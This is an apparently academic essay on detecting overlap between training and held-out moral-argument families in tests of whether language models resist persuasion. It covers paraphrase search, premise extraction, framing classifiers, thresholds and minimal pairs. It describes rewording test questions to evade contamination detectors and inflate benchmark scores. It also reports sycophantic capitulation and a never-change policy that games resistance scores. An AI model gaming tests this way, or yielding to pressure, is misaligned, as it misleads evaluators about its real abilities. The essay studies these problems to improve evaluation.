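Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword test questions until a detection program no longer flagged them. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, although an n-gram search would have found no contamination in the training data.

They also compared detection methods on pairs of questions, half of them reworded versions of the same question and half random. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, with recall, the share of real matches that the method flags:

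F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, question-answering model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding shortlist checked by a language model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The n-gram search found none of the reworded questions. Embeddings found most of them in some subjects, but the multilingual model nearly failed in US history. The combined method was always close to perfect.

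Filters do no better on naturally occurring paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several standard filters to the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the duplicates of problems from the Codeforces programming contests and 0.57% of those from a set of basic Python exercises. Hashing with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 removed almost nothing.

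Some developers still rely on n-grams alone. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a more thorough procedure. A program strips out templates that recur across a data set and shortlists possible matches, using n-grams to find copies and embeddings to find paraphrases. A language model then classifies each shortlisted pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer, a leak of the method, an overlap in style only or no contamination. The developers remove the severe cases.

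To test this procedure, they altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, from adding typos to translating them, producing more than 10,000 variants. The judge identified 87.5% of the variants from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other. It wrongly flagged one of a similar number of distractors from the same fields. But every variant was derived from a test question, so the result is little evidence of whether the judge could match two independent texts that share only a method.

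This procedure would need two changes to work on moral arguments. It would have to keep recurring templates, because stripping them out would remove some of the moves the developer is looking for. The judge would also have to count overlap in style, which it currently treats as harmless, because in a persuasion test a shared emotional style may be what the model has learned to refuse.

The shortlist must also be long enough. In the data of Spiesberger and colleagues, the nearest neighbour was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate among their 100 nearest neighbours. On 190 pairs labelled by people, the language model that judged their pairs flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs labelled as subsets, which are partial matches. Missing partial matches would also matter for arguments, because a guilt appeal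 may be one sentence in a long text. A search can therefore show that two families overlap, but it can't rule overlap out. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) makes the same point about detection in general.

### Shared premises

Here is an argument for cheating in a good cause:

> Your sister's clinic treats hundreds of villagers, and it closes unless she passes this exam. Send her the answers.

And here is one for harming one person to save many:

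> One stranger under anaesthetic would feel nothing, while five patients could go home to their children. Begin the operation.

The two arguments share only the word "the", so their Jaccard similarity is 1 ÷ 37, or about 0.03. Yet both depend on the unstated premise that an act is permissible if it leads to better results than refusing would. A developer has to write out each argument's premises and compare those, instead of the texts, to find such a link.

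A language model can do the first part. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a model receives a stated premise and a claim and supplies one, two or three intermediate premises that connect them. Software then translates the statements into logical formulas so that a test can check whether the claim follows. For the cheating argument, the intermediate premises might be that the villagers gain more than anyone loses by the fraud, and that an act is permissible if it leads to better results than refusing would. The conclusion doesn't follow without the second of these, so the test would detect that it was missing.

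The developer then compares premises by entailment. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two premises match if each entails the other. Sometimes the entailment runs in only one direction. The rule that any act with the best results is permissible entails that a lie with the best results is permissible, but not the reverse. Such a pair consists of a general rule and one of its applications, and someone should read it before deciding whether it counts. The result for a whole family is

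premise overlap = held-out arguments with a premise that matches one in training ÷ all held-out arguments.

In the 600-argument example, the overlap is 20% if we count just the arguments labelled "only outcomes matter". It rises to 50% if extraction shows that the triage arguments depend on the same premise.

Argument-mining researchers often match arguments to key points, which are short statements that each sum up several arguments. The standard data set, ArgKP21, contains 27,519 pairs of an argument and a key point, each labelled as matching or not, according to *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025). One of the systems in *ArgCMV* (2025) compares two arguments directly, predicts whether they share a key point and, if so, generates it. Many argument pairs in the ArgCMV data set share more than one key point.

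Many of these labels may be wrong. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, had people reread the ArgKP21 test set. The readers judged that only 68% of the arguments assigned to a key point expressed its reasoning. On one topic, they also checked the arguments labelled as matching no key point and found that about two-thirds did match one. Only one reader judged each topic's groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a program trained on such labels is likely to merge different premises and miss real matches.

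Many of the key points also repeat one another. In a list of five reasons for compulsory childhood vaccination, a reader reduced four to one idea, that vaccination saves lives. Some of the four state that outcome, and others state how vaccination achieves it, such as by preventing the spread of disease. Premises therefore need a common level of generality. A workable rule is to write each one without mentioning the topic, but specifically enough that a reasonable person could reject it. If premises are too general, nearly every argument will match on some truism, such as that we should do what we have most reason to do.

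The clearest comparison of search methods comes from software engineering. Programming teams keep records of their design decisions, and a decision may depend on an earlier one that its record doesn't mention. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, count an earlier decision as a premise if reversing it would force the team to review the later one. They hid the reference numbers in 60 records and tested how well different methods picked out the premises from a list of earlier decisions.

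For 11 of the 61 premises, the later record contained fewer than half the words in the title. Word overlap found none of these 11, embeddings found 9%, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B found 76%. Finding premises in moral arguments is probably harder, since the model would have to write the premise itself instead of choosing it from a list.

When Qwen reasoned before answering, its recall of premises that the later record doesn't mention rose from 67% to 94%, while its overall precision fell from 68% to 62%. Much of the gain in recall may come from flagging more candidates. When Sandulu and colleagues used word overlap to flag as many candidates as Qwen did, the recall of word overlap rose by 69% as much as Qwen's.

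People should check a sample of the extracted premises by writing their own list before they see the model's, because a reviewer who only approves or rejects the model's premises will not notice the missing ones. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026), people accepted most of what the models had extracted but consistently added more. The models were also more cautious than people about inferring unstated content in socially rich texts, which include most moral arguments.

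*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared its arguments with those in an earlier test set and found a conceptually similar argument on 10% of its topics. The chosen topics lacked a strong moral component, however, and moral arguments may overlap more.

### Shared framings

To find shared framings, a developer labels every argument and compares the labels across families. Either a language model with a codebook or a smaller trained classifier can do the labelling. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for four strategies. Causal arguments point to consequences, empirical ones cite evidence, emotional ones use language that arouses emotion, and moral ones appeal to right and wrong.

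The training data came from debates between language models on 146 controversial topics, with eight debates on each topic and 11,420 arguments in total. In every debate, the models were told either to use or to avoid one of the strategies. Each strategy was present in some debates on a topic and absent from others, so the classifier could not infer the strategy from the topic.

Five copies of GPT-4o, each with a different demographic profile, then rated how clearly every argument used each strategy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ji and colleagues averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1:

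score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4.

For example, ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 average 4, which gives a score of 0.75. RoBERTa, a small language model, learned to predict these scores from the text.

The classifier was trained on 101 political topics. On those topics, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with GPT-4o's scores, depending on the strategy, where 1 means an identical ordering. On 25 non-political topics, the range was 0.85 to 0.92. The change of topic hardly affected the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o, and a search across topic families requires this kind of transfer.

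But these figures come from debates that language models wrote and GPT-4o rated. The final classifier's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.61 to 0.73 on generated debates and 0.57 to 0.62 on US presidential debates. The human ratings are also noisy, with kappa averaging only 0.32 even when Ji and colleagues reduced them to yes or no. The classifier also did worse on less formal text. Charity appeals that people had labelled as logical scored only 0.047 higher for causal reasoning than other appeals.

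The classifier's four labels are also too few for a test of resistance. Fear and hope both count as emotional. Language about compassion or betrayal counts as moral, so an appeal to guilt could score highly as both emotional and moral. A developer could use the classifier to find emotional and moral arguments, then have a language model name the specific appeal in each.

The next step is a table of framings by family. Suppose that the arguments in the 600-argument example combined several framings, as real ones do, and that an annotator marked all of them:

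| Topic family | Arguments | Guilt | Urgency | Flattery | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Lying to a patient | 100 | 70 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Covering up for a colleague | 100 | 15 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| Cheating for a good cause | 100 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Favouring one's own group | 100 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| **Held out: move shared with training** | 70 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
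| **Held out: wartime triage analogy** | 30 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The triage arguments were the only new ones in the test. In this version, 18 of the 30 are also urgent and four appeal to guilt. If one argument does both, 21 have a framing that occurs in training, and only nine are new in both argument and framing.

How often a framing occurs in training also matters. Urgency appears in 90 of the 500 training arguments, which gives a model many examples to learn from, but a model probably learns little from a framing that appears two or three times. The developer can set a minimum count, although any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. The table shows only which framings are available to the model, and testing whether the model relies on them requires a separate experiment.

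### How far framing alone moves a moral judgment

Emotional framings need a separate search because they can change a moral judgment even when every premise stays the same. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, researchers used GPT-5.1 to add an emotion to descriptions of everyday acts. For example, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one feels either joy or remorse. Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

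On 4,678 situations about which people disagree, positive emotions raised the ratings of the small model Qwen-3-8B by 1.21 points on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed less, rising by 0.12 with positive emotions and falling by 0.24 with negative ones. In a second data set, models sometimes rated unreasonable claims above reasonable ones. Llama-3.1-8B did so most often, at a rate of 20%.

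The direction of the effect depended on the emotion. Remorse made the models judge acts more acceptable, although it is a negative emotion. A label such as "negative framing" would therefore group appeals that have opposite effects. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and their ratings did not show the consistent pattern found in most models. On average, both positive and negative emotions raised their ratings slightly.

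Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, left the moral scenario untouched and put something unrelated in front of it. They collected 60 such distractors, half of them short texts and half images, with pleasant, neutral and unpleasant examples of each. An unpleasant text might describe a foul smell. The model then chose between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it. The outcome measure was

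probability of the moral action = p(follows the rule) ÷ [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)].

Unpleasant texts lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average for Llama-3.2-3B, even in scenarios with a clearly right answer. The unpleasantness itself seems to explain less than half of that drop. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by little more than 10 points in any model, and even pleasant texts lowered it for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's behaviour did not change significantly.

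In van Nuenen's study of everyday dilemmas, four models judged who was at fault in the original posts and in the rewritten versions. Their repeated judgments of the originals showed how often a verdict changes by chance. A smaller experiment on 100 of the originals varied the instructions.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same dilemma judged again) | 8.3% |
| Surface details, such as the weather | 7.5% |
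| A persuasive cue, such as "everyone agrees with me" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation required before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or fixed answer options | 55.0% |

Surface edits had no more effect than repeating the question, but changing the point of view altered almost a quarter of the verdicts. A search should therefore record who narrates each argument as well as which emotion it uses. If every training argument addresses the model as "you" and the held-out arguments describe a third person, the families differ in a way that a codebook of emotions would not capture. The instructions should be identical for all families, since changing them had about as much effect as changing the point of view.

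Persuasive cues changed verdicts only slightly more often than asking the same question again did, and not always in the intended direction. For example, narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong received more blame.

None of these studies tests an appeal that presses the model to abandon its answer. The emotions are the narrator's, and the distractors are unrelated to the dilemma. The studies show that framing can change a verdict, but not that a model trained to resist one framing will recognise it in another argument family. In the emotion study, the effects were generally smaller in larger models, so they may be weaker in current ones.

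### Setting a threshold

Most of these measures produce a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score counts as sharing a move. The best basis for that decision is a set of labelled pairs. The developer selects pairs of one training and one held-out argument across the whole range of scores, and two people mark whether each pair shares a move. Suppose that 50 of 200 labelled pairs do:

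| Threshold | Pairs flagged | Of these, pairs that share a move | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 130 | 48 | 37% | 96% |

Accuracy should be measured on different pairs from those used to set the threshold. Sandulu and colleagues did this, and they also calculated the best F1 that any threshold could have produced on their test records. For word overlap it was 0.489, compared with 0.756 for Qwen3.8-27B, so tuning the threshold cannot make up for a measure unsuited to finding premises.

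One similarity threshold may not suit every family. In the embeddings Yang and colleagues studied, a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but would have missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The labelled sample should therefore include pairs from every family.

A search can also look more precise on a sample than it is on the full data if matches are more common in the sample. In the 600-argument example, 4,900 of the 50,000 pairs share a move. If a language model flagged 80% of the pairs that share one and 5% of those that don't, its precision would be 80 ÷ 85, or 94%, in a sample with equal numbers of each. Across all 50,000 pairs, it would flag 3,920 correctly and 2,255 incorrectly, a precision of 63%.

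Small error rates add up when the developer uses pairs to classify whole arguments. The model compares each triage argument with 500 training arguments, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 mistaken flags. If one flag were enough to classify an argument as bridging, no triage argument would count as new. A held-out emergency argument would get about 55 flags, most of them correct, so requiring 40 flags would separate the two kinds of argument in this case. That rule would miss moves that appear in only a few training arguments, so someone has to read the flagged pairs to find them.

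False alarms and misses affect the results differently. Suppose the trained model resists 90% of arguments with a familiar move and 50% of new ones. A miss counts an argument with a familiar move as new. If 10 of 30 supposedly new arguments are misses, measured resistance to new arguments will be (20 × 50% + 10 × 90%) ÷ 30, or about 63%, instead of 50%. Collecting more arguments and searching them in the same way will not correct this error.

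A false alarm removes an argument that is actually new. If the developer loses 10 of 30 new arguments this way, the estimate stays at 50% on average, provided the lost ones are typical. But its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an estimate, rises from about 9 to 11 percentage points. A low threshold is therefore safer for a claim about new arguments. If too few arguments remain to measure anything, the developer should write more arguments with new moves instead of raising the threshold.

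## Testing whether a model relies on what the families share

In the 600-argument example, 70 of the 100 held-out arguments use a move that also occurs in training. That overlap is the same whether the model refuses every argument that uses a familiar move or has learned what is wrong with the arguments, so the developer has to test the model itself.

Most of the available tests come from research on sentence classifiers, and the rest come from studies of pressure on factual questions. No published study appears to have applied them to a model trained against moral arguments.

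### Why overlap does not prove reliance

A model can learn from data full of cues to the right answer without depending on those cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences left cues to the answer in them. RoBERTa chose correctly among the three answers 70% of the time when it was given only the second sentence, and 91% when it was given both.

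Srikanth and Rudinger then took 600 examples, from this task and a related one, that simple programs could solve using such cues. They kept the sentence with the cue and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one example, the second sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence contradicts this by putting her in a green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the second sentence would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

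RoBERTa, trained on full examples, was right 75% to 90% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% on the eighth. A program that counts words and short phrases was right on only 16% of the edited examples from the first task and 24% of those from the second. Both were trained on the same data, but only RoBERTa usually answered correctly despite the cues. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call good results from partial input "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the rest of the text but don't prove that it is.

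### What a cue is worth

Niven and Kao provide the best-known example of a model that relied on cues, in a task that required choosing between two candidate premises. Their measures, coverage and productivity, also show how much a program could improve its score by using a rhetorical move without evaluating the arguments.

Suppose a test has ten items. Each consists of a bad and a sound argument on the same question, and the model has to pick the bad one. Guilt appeals occur in them as follows:

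| Where the guilt appeal occurs | Items |
|---|---|
| Only in the bad argument | 5 |
| Only in the sound argument | 1 |
| In both | 2 |
| In neither | 2 |

The guilt appeal occurs in only one of the two arguments in 5 + 1 = 6 items, a count that Niven and Kao call its applicability. A program that always picks the argument with the guilt appeal is right on five of those six items, so

productivity = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83,

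coverage = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60.

On the other four items, the program has to guess. Its expected accuracy is

coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 0.5 = 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

It would get 70% without judging a single argument.

A cue that looks harmless alone can matter in combination with others. In Niven and Kao's test set, the word "not" had a coverage of 77% but a productivity of only 52%. By the same formula, a program using only this cue would be right about 51.5% of the time. Yet BERT reached 71% when given only the candidate premises, without the argument they were meant to support. Its best score on the full task was 77%, and untrained people averaged about 80%.

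Adding back just the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding back just the claim raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for all of BERT's performance. Adding up gains from the best of 20 runs is imprecise, but the medians were also close, at 71.2% for the full task and 67.5% for the premises alone.

Their adversarial test set removes these cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other premise the right one. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the premise that all other search engines redirect to Google changes from wrong to right. Each premise is right once and wrong once, so no word in it can have a productivity above 50%.

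After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored set, which is chance. When Niven and Kao also trained it on negated items, it did better than chance again. Mirroring removes only the cues it balances, and they attribute the improvement to remaining patterns that link words in the claims to words in the premises.

### A classifier that sees only the moves

To apply this method to a test of resistance, the developer replaces each argument with a list of its moves, such as "guilt, urgency". The developer then trains a simple classifier to predict from these lists whether the rewarded response is to keep the answer or change it. This requires both bad and sound arguments, because with only bad ones the classifier would learn to predict "keep" every time.

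Suppose the held-out family in the 600-argument example also contains 100 sound arguments. Fifty report a new fact, a move that occurred only in sound arguments during training. Another 20 use guilt or an emergency, which occurred mostly in bad arguments during training, and the other 30 use the triage analogy, which did not occur in training.

| Held-out arguments | Number | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
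| Bad, familiar move | 70 | 70 |
| Bad, triage analogy | 30 | about 15 |
| Sound, new fact | 50 | 50 |
| Sound, guilt or emergency | 20 | 0 |
| Sound, triage analogy | 30 | about 15 |
| **All** | **200** | **about 150 (75%)** |

If the trained language model scores 78% on the same arguments, the moves alone could explain nearly all of its advantage over guessing. The 20 sound arguments that use guilt or an emergency test whether they do. The classifier gets all 20 wrong, so a language model that gets most of them right must be using something besides the moves.

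Models newer than BERT (2018) can also exploit partial input. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that large language models given only a few examples can answer multiple-choice questions with high accuracy without seeing the question.

A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the data are free of cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined sentence pairs that programs could not solve from the second sentence alone. A program given one additional word solved 15% of them. In moral arguments, an appeal to guilt might predict refusal only in medical cases, and a classifier given only the move, not the setting, would miss the pattern.

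### Deleting what the families share

Another way to test reliance is to delete the shared feature and see whether the model's responses change. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did this with argument-mining models that seemed to generalise well. On the cross-topic split of the eight-topic corpus, their average macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, was .642. A model that also trained on the held-out topic scored .665, so keeping the topic out of training seemed to lower the score only slightly.

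Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to list the 20 most heavily weighted words for each topic. They report that 62.5% were topic words such as "guns" or "uniforms". The share is closer to a third when counted from the categories in their own word list, but topic words still outnumber argument words such as "if" by nearly three to one. The gun control list contains no argument words. These weights are only a rough guide, because LIME can be unstable and the totals favour frequent words.

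The deletion experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained new models on text with all nouns, verbs and adjectives removed, except for 67 that occur in all eight topics. This left mainly closed-class words, such as "if", "the" and "because". They then tested both kinds of model on the original corpus and on two others with more distant topics.

| Test data | Model with all words | Model with closed-class and shared words |
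|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, held-out topics | .642 | .501 |
| IBM corpus, 50 topics | .656 | .670 |
| Vaccination debates | .504 | .569 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the original corpus has three classes and the others have two. The topic words helped on closely related topics and hurt on distant ones, although the difference on the IBM corpus is small. Neither model did well on the distant corpora, where a model trained on all four of the study's data sets scored .813 and .856. The score of .642 still came partly from words that would not help on an unrelated topic.

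In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) ran a larger study with the opposite deletion. They trained four models on each of 17 data sets and tested them on all 17. The average score from training and testing on the same data set was 0.79. Of the scores on other data sets, 97% were lower than that, and 62% were below 0.65.

Feger and colleagues then removed function words, connectives such as "because", and punctuation, which together make up about half of an average sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". BERT's average score fell only from .58 to .56, and RoBERTa's stayed at .57. WRAP, a model with extra training on the structure of arguments, fell from .61 to .56. They take this as a sign that the standard models had learned what arguments are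 about more than how they work.

The averages could not fall much, since guessing between two equally common labels gives about 0.5. Scores on the data set used for training could fall further, and the best result there fell by 0.07 on average. The models used function words but performed fairly well without them.

Transfer is poor partly because the data sets define arguments differently. In most of the 17 data sets, a sentence is an argument if it contains a claim, while in the corpus that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used, it must contain evidence or reasoning. Another data set identifies arguments by five markers, including "so", "if" and "but". A model that learns one definition will make errors under another even if it uses no shortcut. Resistance tests have the same problem if the annotators of two families apply different standards for a sound argument.

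Results on the data set built on five markers also confirm that deletion can detect reliance. The best score was .96 with the markers and .59 without them.

Models trained on the same data may rely on different features. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) removed information about topic-specific vocabulary from the internal representations of several language models, then used those representations for tasks such as identifying names and parts of speech. BERT and BART lost little accuracy and sometimes improved, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa lost much more. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

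For the transplant argument, the developer would delete "If you refuse, you will be responsible for their deaths" and ask the model again. Removing an emotional appeal should usually make a bad argument less persuasive, so refusals should rise or stay level. If refusals fall, the appeal was probably triggering them. But a model may refuse to take a healthy person's organs regardless of the other text, in which case the deletion would not show whether the model also relies on the appeal.

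Deletion also shortens the text and may make it less coherent, so the developer needs a control in which a different sentence of similar length is removed. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in a related experiment, which reduced Qwen3.5-9B's attention to words that apply pressure and increased its attention to words that supply information. The model then followed the information 54.1 percentage points more often than it followed the pressure. When the same adjustments were made to equal numbers of randomly chosen words, the gap was 11.8 points.

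### The same move in a bad and a sound argument

A minimal pair is a pair of texts that are alike except for the one feature that decides the right answer. To test reliance on a move, the developer puts the same move in a bad argument and in a sound one. Suppose the question is whether a surgeon may take a visitor's organs to save five patients, and the model answers no. Here is a bad argument for changing that answer:

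> The visitor is in good health and has no family. If you refuse, you will be responsible for five deaths.

And here is a sound one:

> The visitor died an hour ago and was a registered donor. If you refuse, you will be responsible for five deaths.

Both arguments make the same appeal to guilt, but only the second gives a good reason to change the answer. A model that rejects every appeal to guilt gets only the first right, and a model that accepts every one gets only the second right. To get both right, a model has to consider the visitor's condition and consent.

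Appeals to authority are easy to pair this way because published definitions already separate good uses from bad ones. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a test of models on logical fallacies, defines the authority fallacy as misusing authority, for instance by citing an irrelevant or fake source. *SLURG* (2025), which studies fallacies in online discussion, does not count an appeal to scientific consensus as fallacious. One argument in a pair could cite a cardiologist on heart surgery, and the other could cite the same cardiologist on bridge design.

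"Only outcomes matter" is harder to pair, since people disagree about whether the premise is ever true. A sound partner needs a conclusion that critics of the premise also accept, such as sending the only ambulance to five injured people instead of one. A second person should then judge each argument without seeing the intended answer. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for their edited examples, and kappa was 0.78 for one task and 0.76 for the other.

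A wrong answer on a sound argument can have several causes, and a version of the argument without the guilt sentence helps to separate them. Suppose three trained models each reject 47 of 50 bad arguments that appeal to guilt. Their results on 50 sound arguments might be:

| Model | Accepts without guilt sentence | Accepts with guilt sentence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 40 | It judges the argument |
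| B | 41 | 12 | It reacts to guilt |
| C | 3 | 2 | It rarely changes its answer |

The three models would look the same if they were tested only on the bad arguments. The developer should also run the pairs on each model before training. If model B already rejected sound arguments with guilt appeals, the training families did not cause the problem. *ArgBench* (2026), which tests language models on many argument tasks, reports in its error analysis that difficulty with emotional language was a frequent source of mistakes.

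Pairs are informative only if their two halves differ only in the feature being tested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports a violation of this rule in SycEval, a test that challenges a model's answers to factual questions. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards, and attributes the difference to timing. But at the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objections named an alternative answer.

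Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming the answer made models adopt it 14 to 49 percentage points more often across five combinations of model and question format. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations.

Even the position of a formatting instruction can change how often a model gives in. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the objection to the question, one small model's rate of giving in rose by 19.0 points and another's fell by 7.8. They also worded the two instructions slightly differently, so position may not explain the whole effect. It is safest to use the same wording and position in both halves of a pair.

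The deciding fact should also vary from pair to pair. If every sound argument mentioned consent, a model could learn to accept any text that contains the word.

### A policy that never changes its answer

Once testers have dropped the questions that a model gets wrong at the start, it can get a perfect score by never changing its mind, provided that every test argument pushes toward a wrong answer. In a family of n arguments, it keeps all n sound answers, so

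resistance = n ÷ n = 100%.

This holds for families of any size, so it holds for every possible split of the data. Neither grouping by premise instead of topic nor removing every bridging argument changes this. The policy also scores 100% on both familiar and new moves, so comparing the two would show no inflation.

Only cases in which the model ought to change its answer can expose this policy. Suppose each of the 100 bad held-out arguments has a sound partner that uses the same move:

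| Policy | Bad arguments rejected | Sound arguments accepted | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects moves seen in training, accepts all others | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Always changes its answer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judges each argument correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first column, the policy that never changes scores the same as the one that judges correctly. All three crude policies average 50% across the first two columns, and none gets any pairs right. A developer should include the never-change policy in every table of results because it needs no model and shows what score is possible without any judgement.

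A model that never changed its answer under pressure would have a sycophancy rate of zero on some measures. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts any change of answer under pressure as sycophancy, whether the first answer was right or wrong. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval's overall rate also includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, as well as from right to wrong.

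Real models can come close to this policy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions together with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, and varied who made the claim. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time. Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, even though the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong for half of the questions. Opus therefore looks much better than Sonnet only when the claim comes from the user.

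Neither model distinguished well between the sources. Opus's two rates differed by six points and Sonnet's by 20, so by this measure Sonnet, which gave in more often, also distinguished between the sources better.

He et al. found a similar trade-off when they tried to reduce sycophancy. Their test, CoPE-Bench, presents each question in six versions. In one, the user asserts one wrong answer while a supplied passage supports another, so the reply shows whether the model kept its own answer, followed the user or followed the passage. One existing method filters the input before the model answers. With this method, the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B followed the user fell from 24.5% to 9.3%, but the rate at which it followed the passage also fell, from 50.5% to 31.3%.

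The passages that conflict with the model's answer are false by design, so following them shows that a model uses what it is given, but not that it can judge evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on factual and numerical questions, training can have the same side effect as filtering.

### Whether rejecting familiar moves is a fault

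Some developers will object that training should teach a model to recognise a manipulative move wherever it occurs. People learn to spot fraud this way. Someone who has seen a few messages threatening to close a bank account within the hour can dismiss a similar threat about a parcel, and that skill is real even though the messages share a trick. Manipulators do reuse the same few moves, so a test without them could be less realistic.

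Base rates make the objection stronger. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 guilt appeals a model receives are manipulative. If it rejects them all on sight, it makes 50 mistakes. If it judges each one and is right 90% of the time, it makes 100. Rejecting them all on sight would be the better policy, even though it fails every minimal pair.

A shared move can carry a real lesson, such as that blame for the consequences of a refusal doesn't by itself justify a wrong act. Minimal pairs distinguish a model that has learned this from one that refuses whenever someone mentions blame. The first model can still agree to use a registered donor's organs when the request mentions blame.

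Some moves have no sound use, so they can't be paired with a sound version. A fabricated citation, for example, is never a reason to believe anything, and a model that knows the citation is fabricated should always disregard it. The developer should list such moves before running the test. Otherwise they could easily explain away any failed pair by deciding afterwards that the move was always manipulative.

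The base-rate argument concerns which policy to deploy, and it depends on how often each kind of argument occurs and how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly refusing a lawful transplant could lead to five deaths. Minimal pairs contain equal numbers of bad and sound arguments, which may be far from their real proportions, so the developer should report the two error rates separately and let others decide how to weight them. Even where rejection on sight makes fewer mistakes, it works only against the moves the model has learned to reject, so a manipulator who fails with guilt can try the wartime triage analogy next.

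## Splitting the arguments so that shared moves stay on one side

A developer can keep a move out of training altogether by treating shared moves as links between arguments and splitting the data so that no link joins a training argument to a held-out one. Biologists have dealt with a similar problem since the early 1990s, in which related proteins on both sides of a split make a program look better than it is. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from biology and chemistry, and no published study appears to have applied them to arguments meant to persuade a model.

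### From a claim to connected groups

The developer first writes down what a good score should show. One possible claim is that the model keeps its answer when faced with moral arguments whose topic and move were both absent from its resistance training. The claim must be limited to that training, because any language model has already been trained on many appeals to guilt in ordinary text.

Writing down the claim a split is meant to test makes it easier to notice when the split holds out the wrong thing. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to choose persuasion strategies and randomly split its data into 3,000 facts for training and 1,919 for testing. Because this split holds out only facts, it can test whether the chosen strategies work on new facts, but not how a model handles a new strategy.

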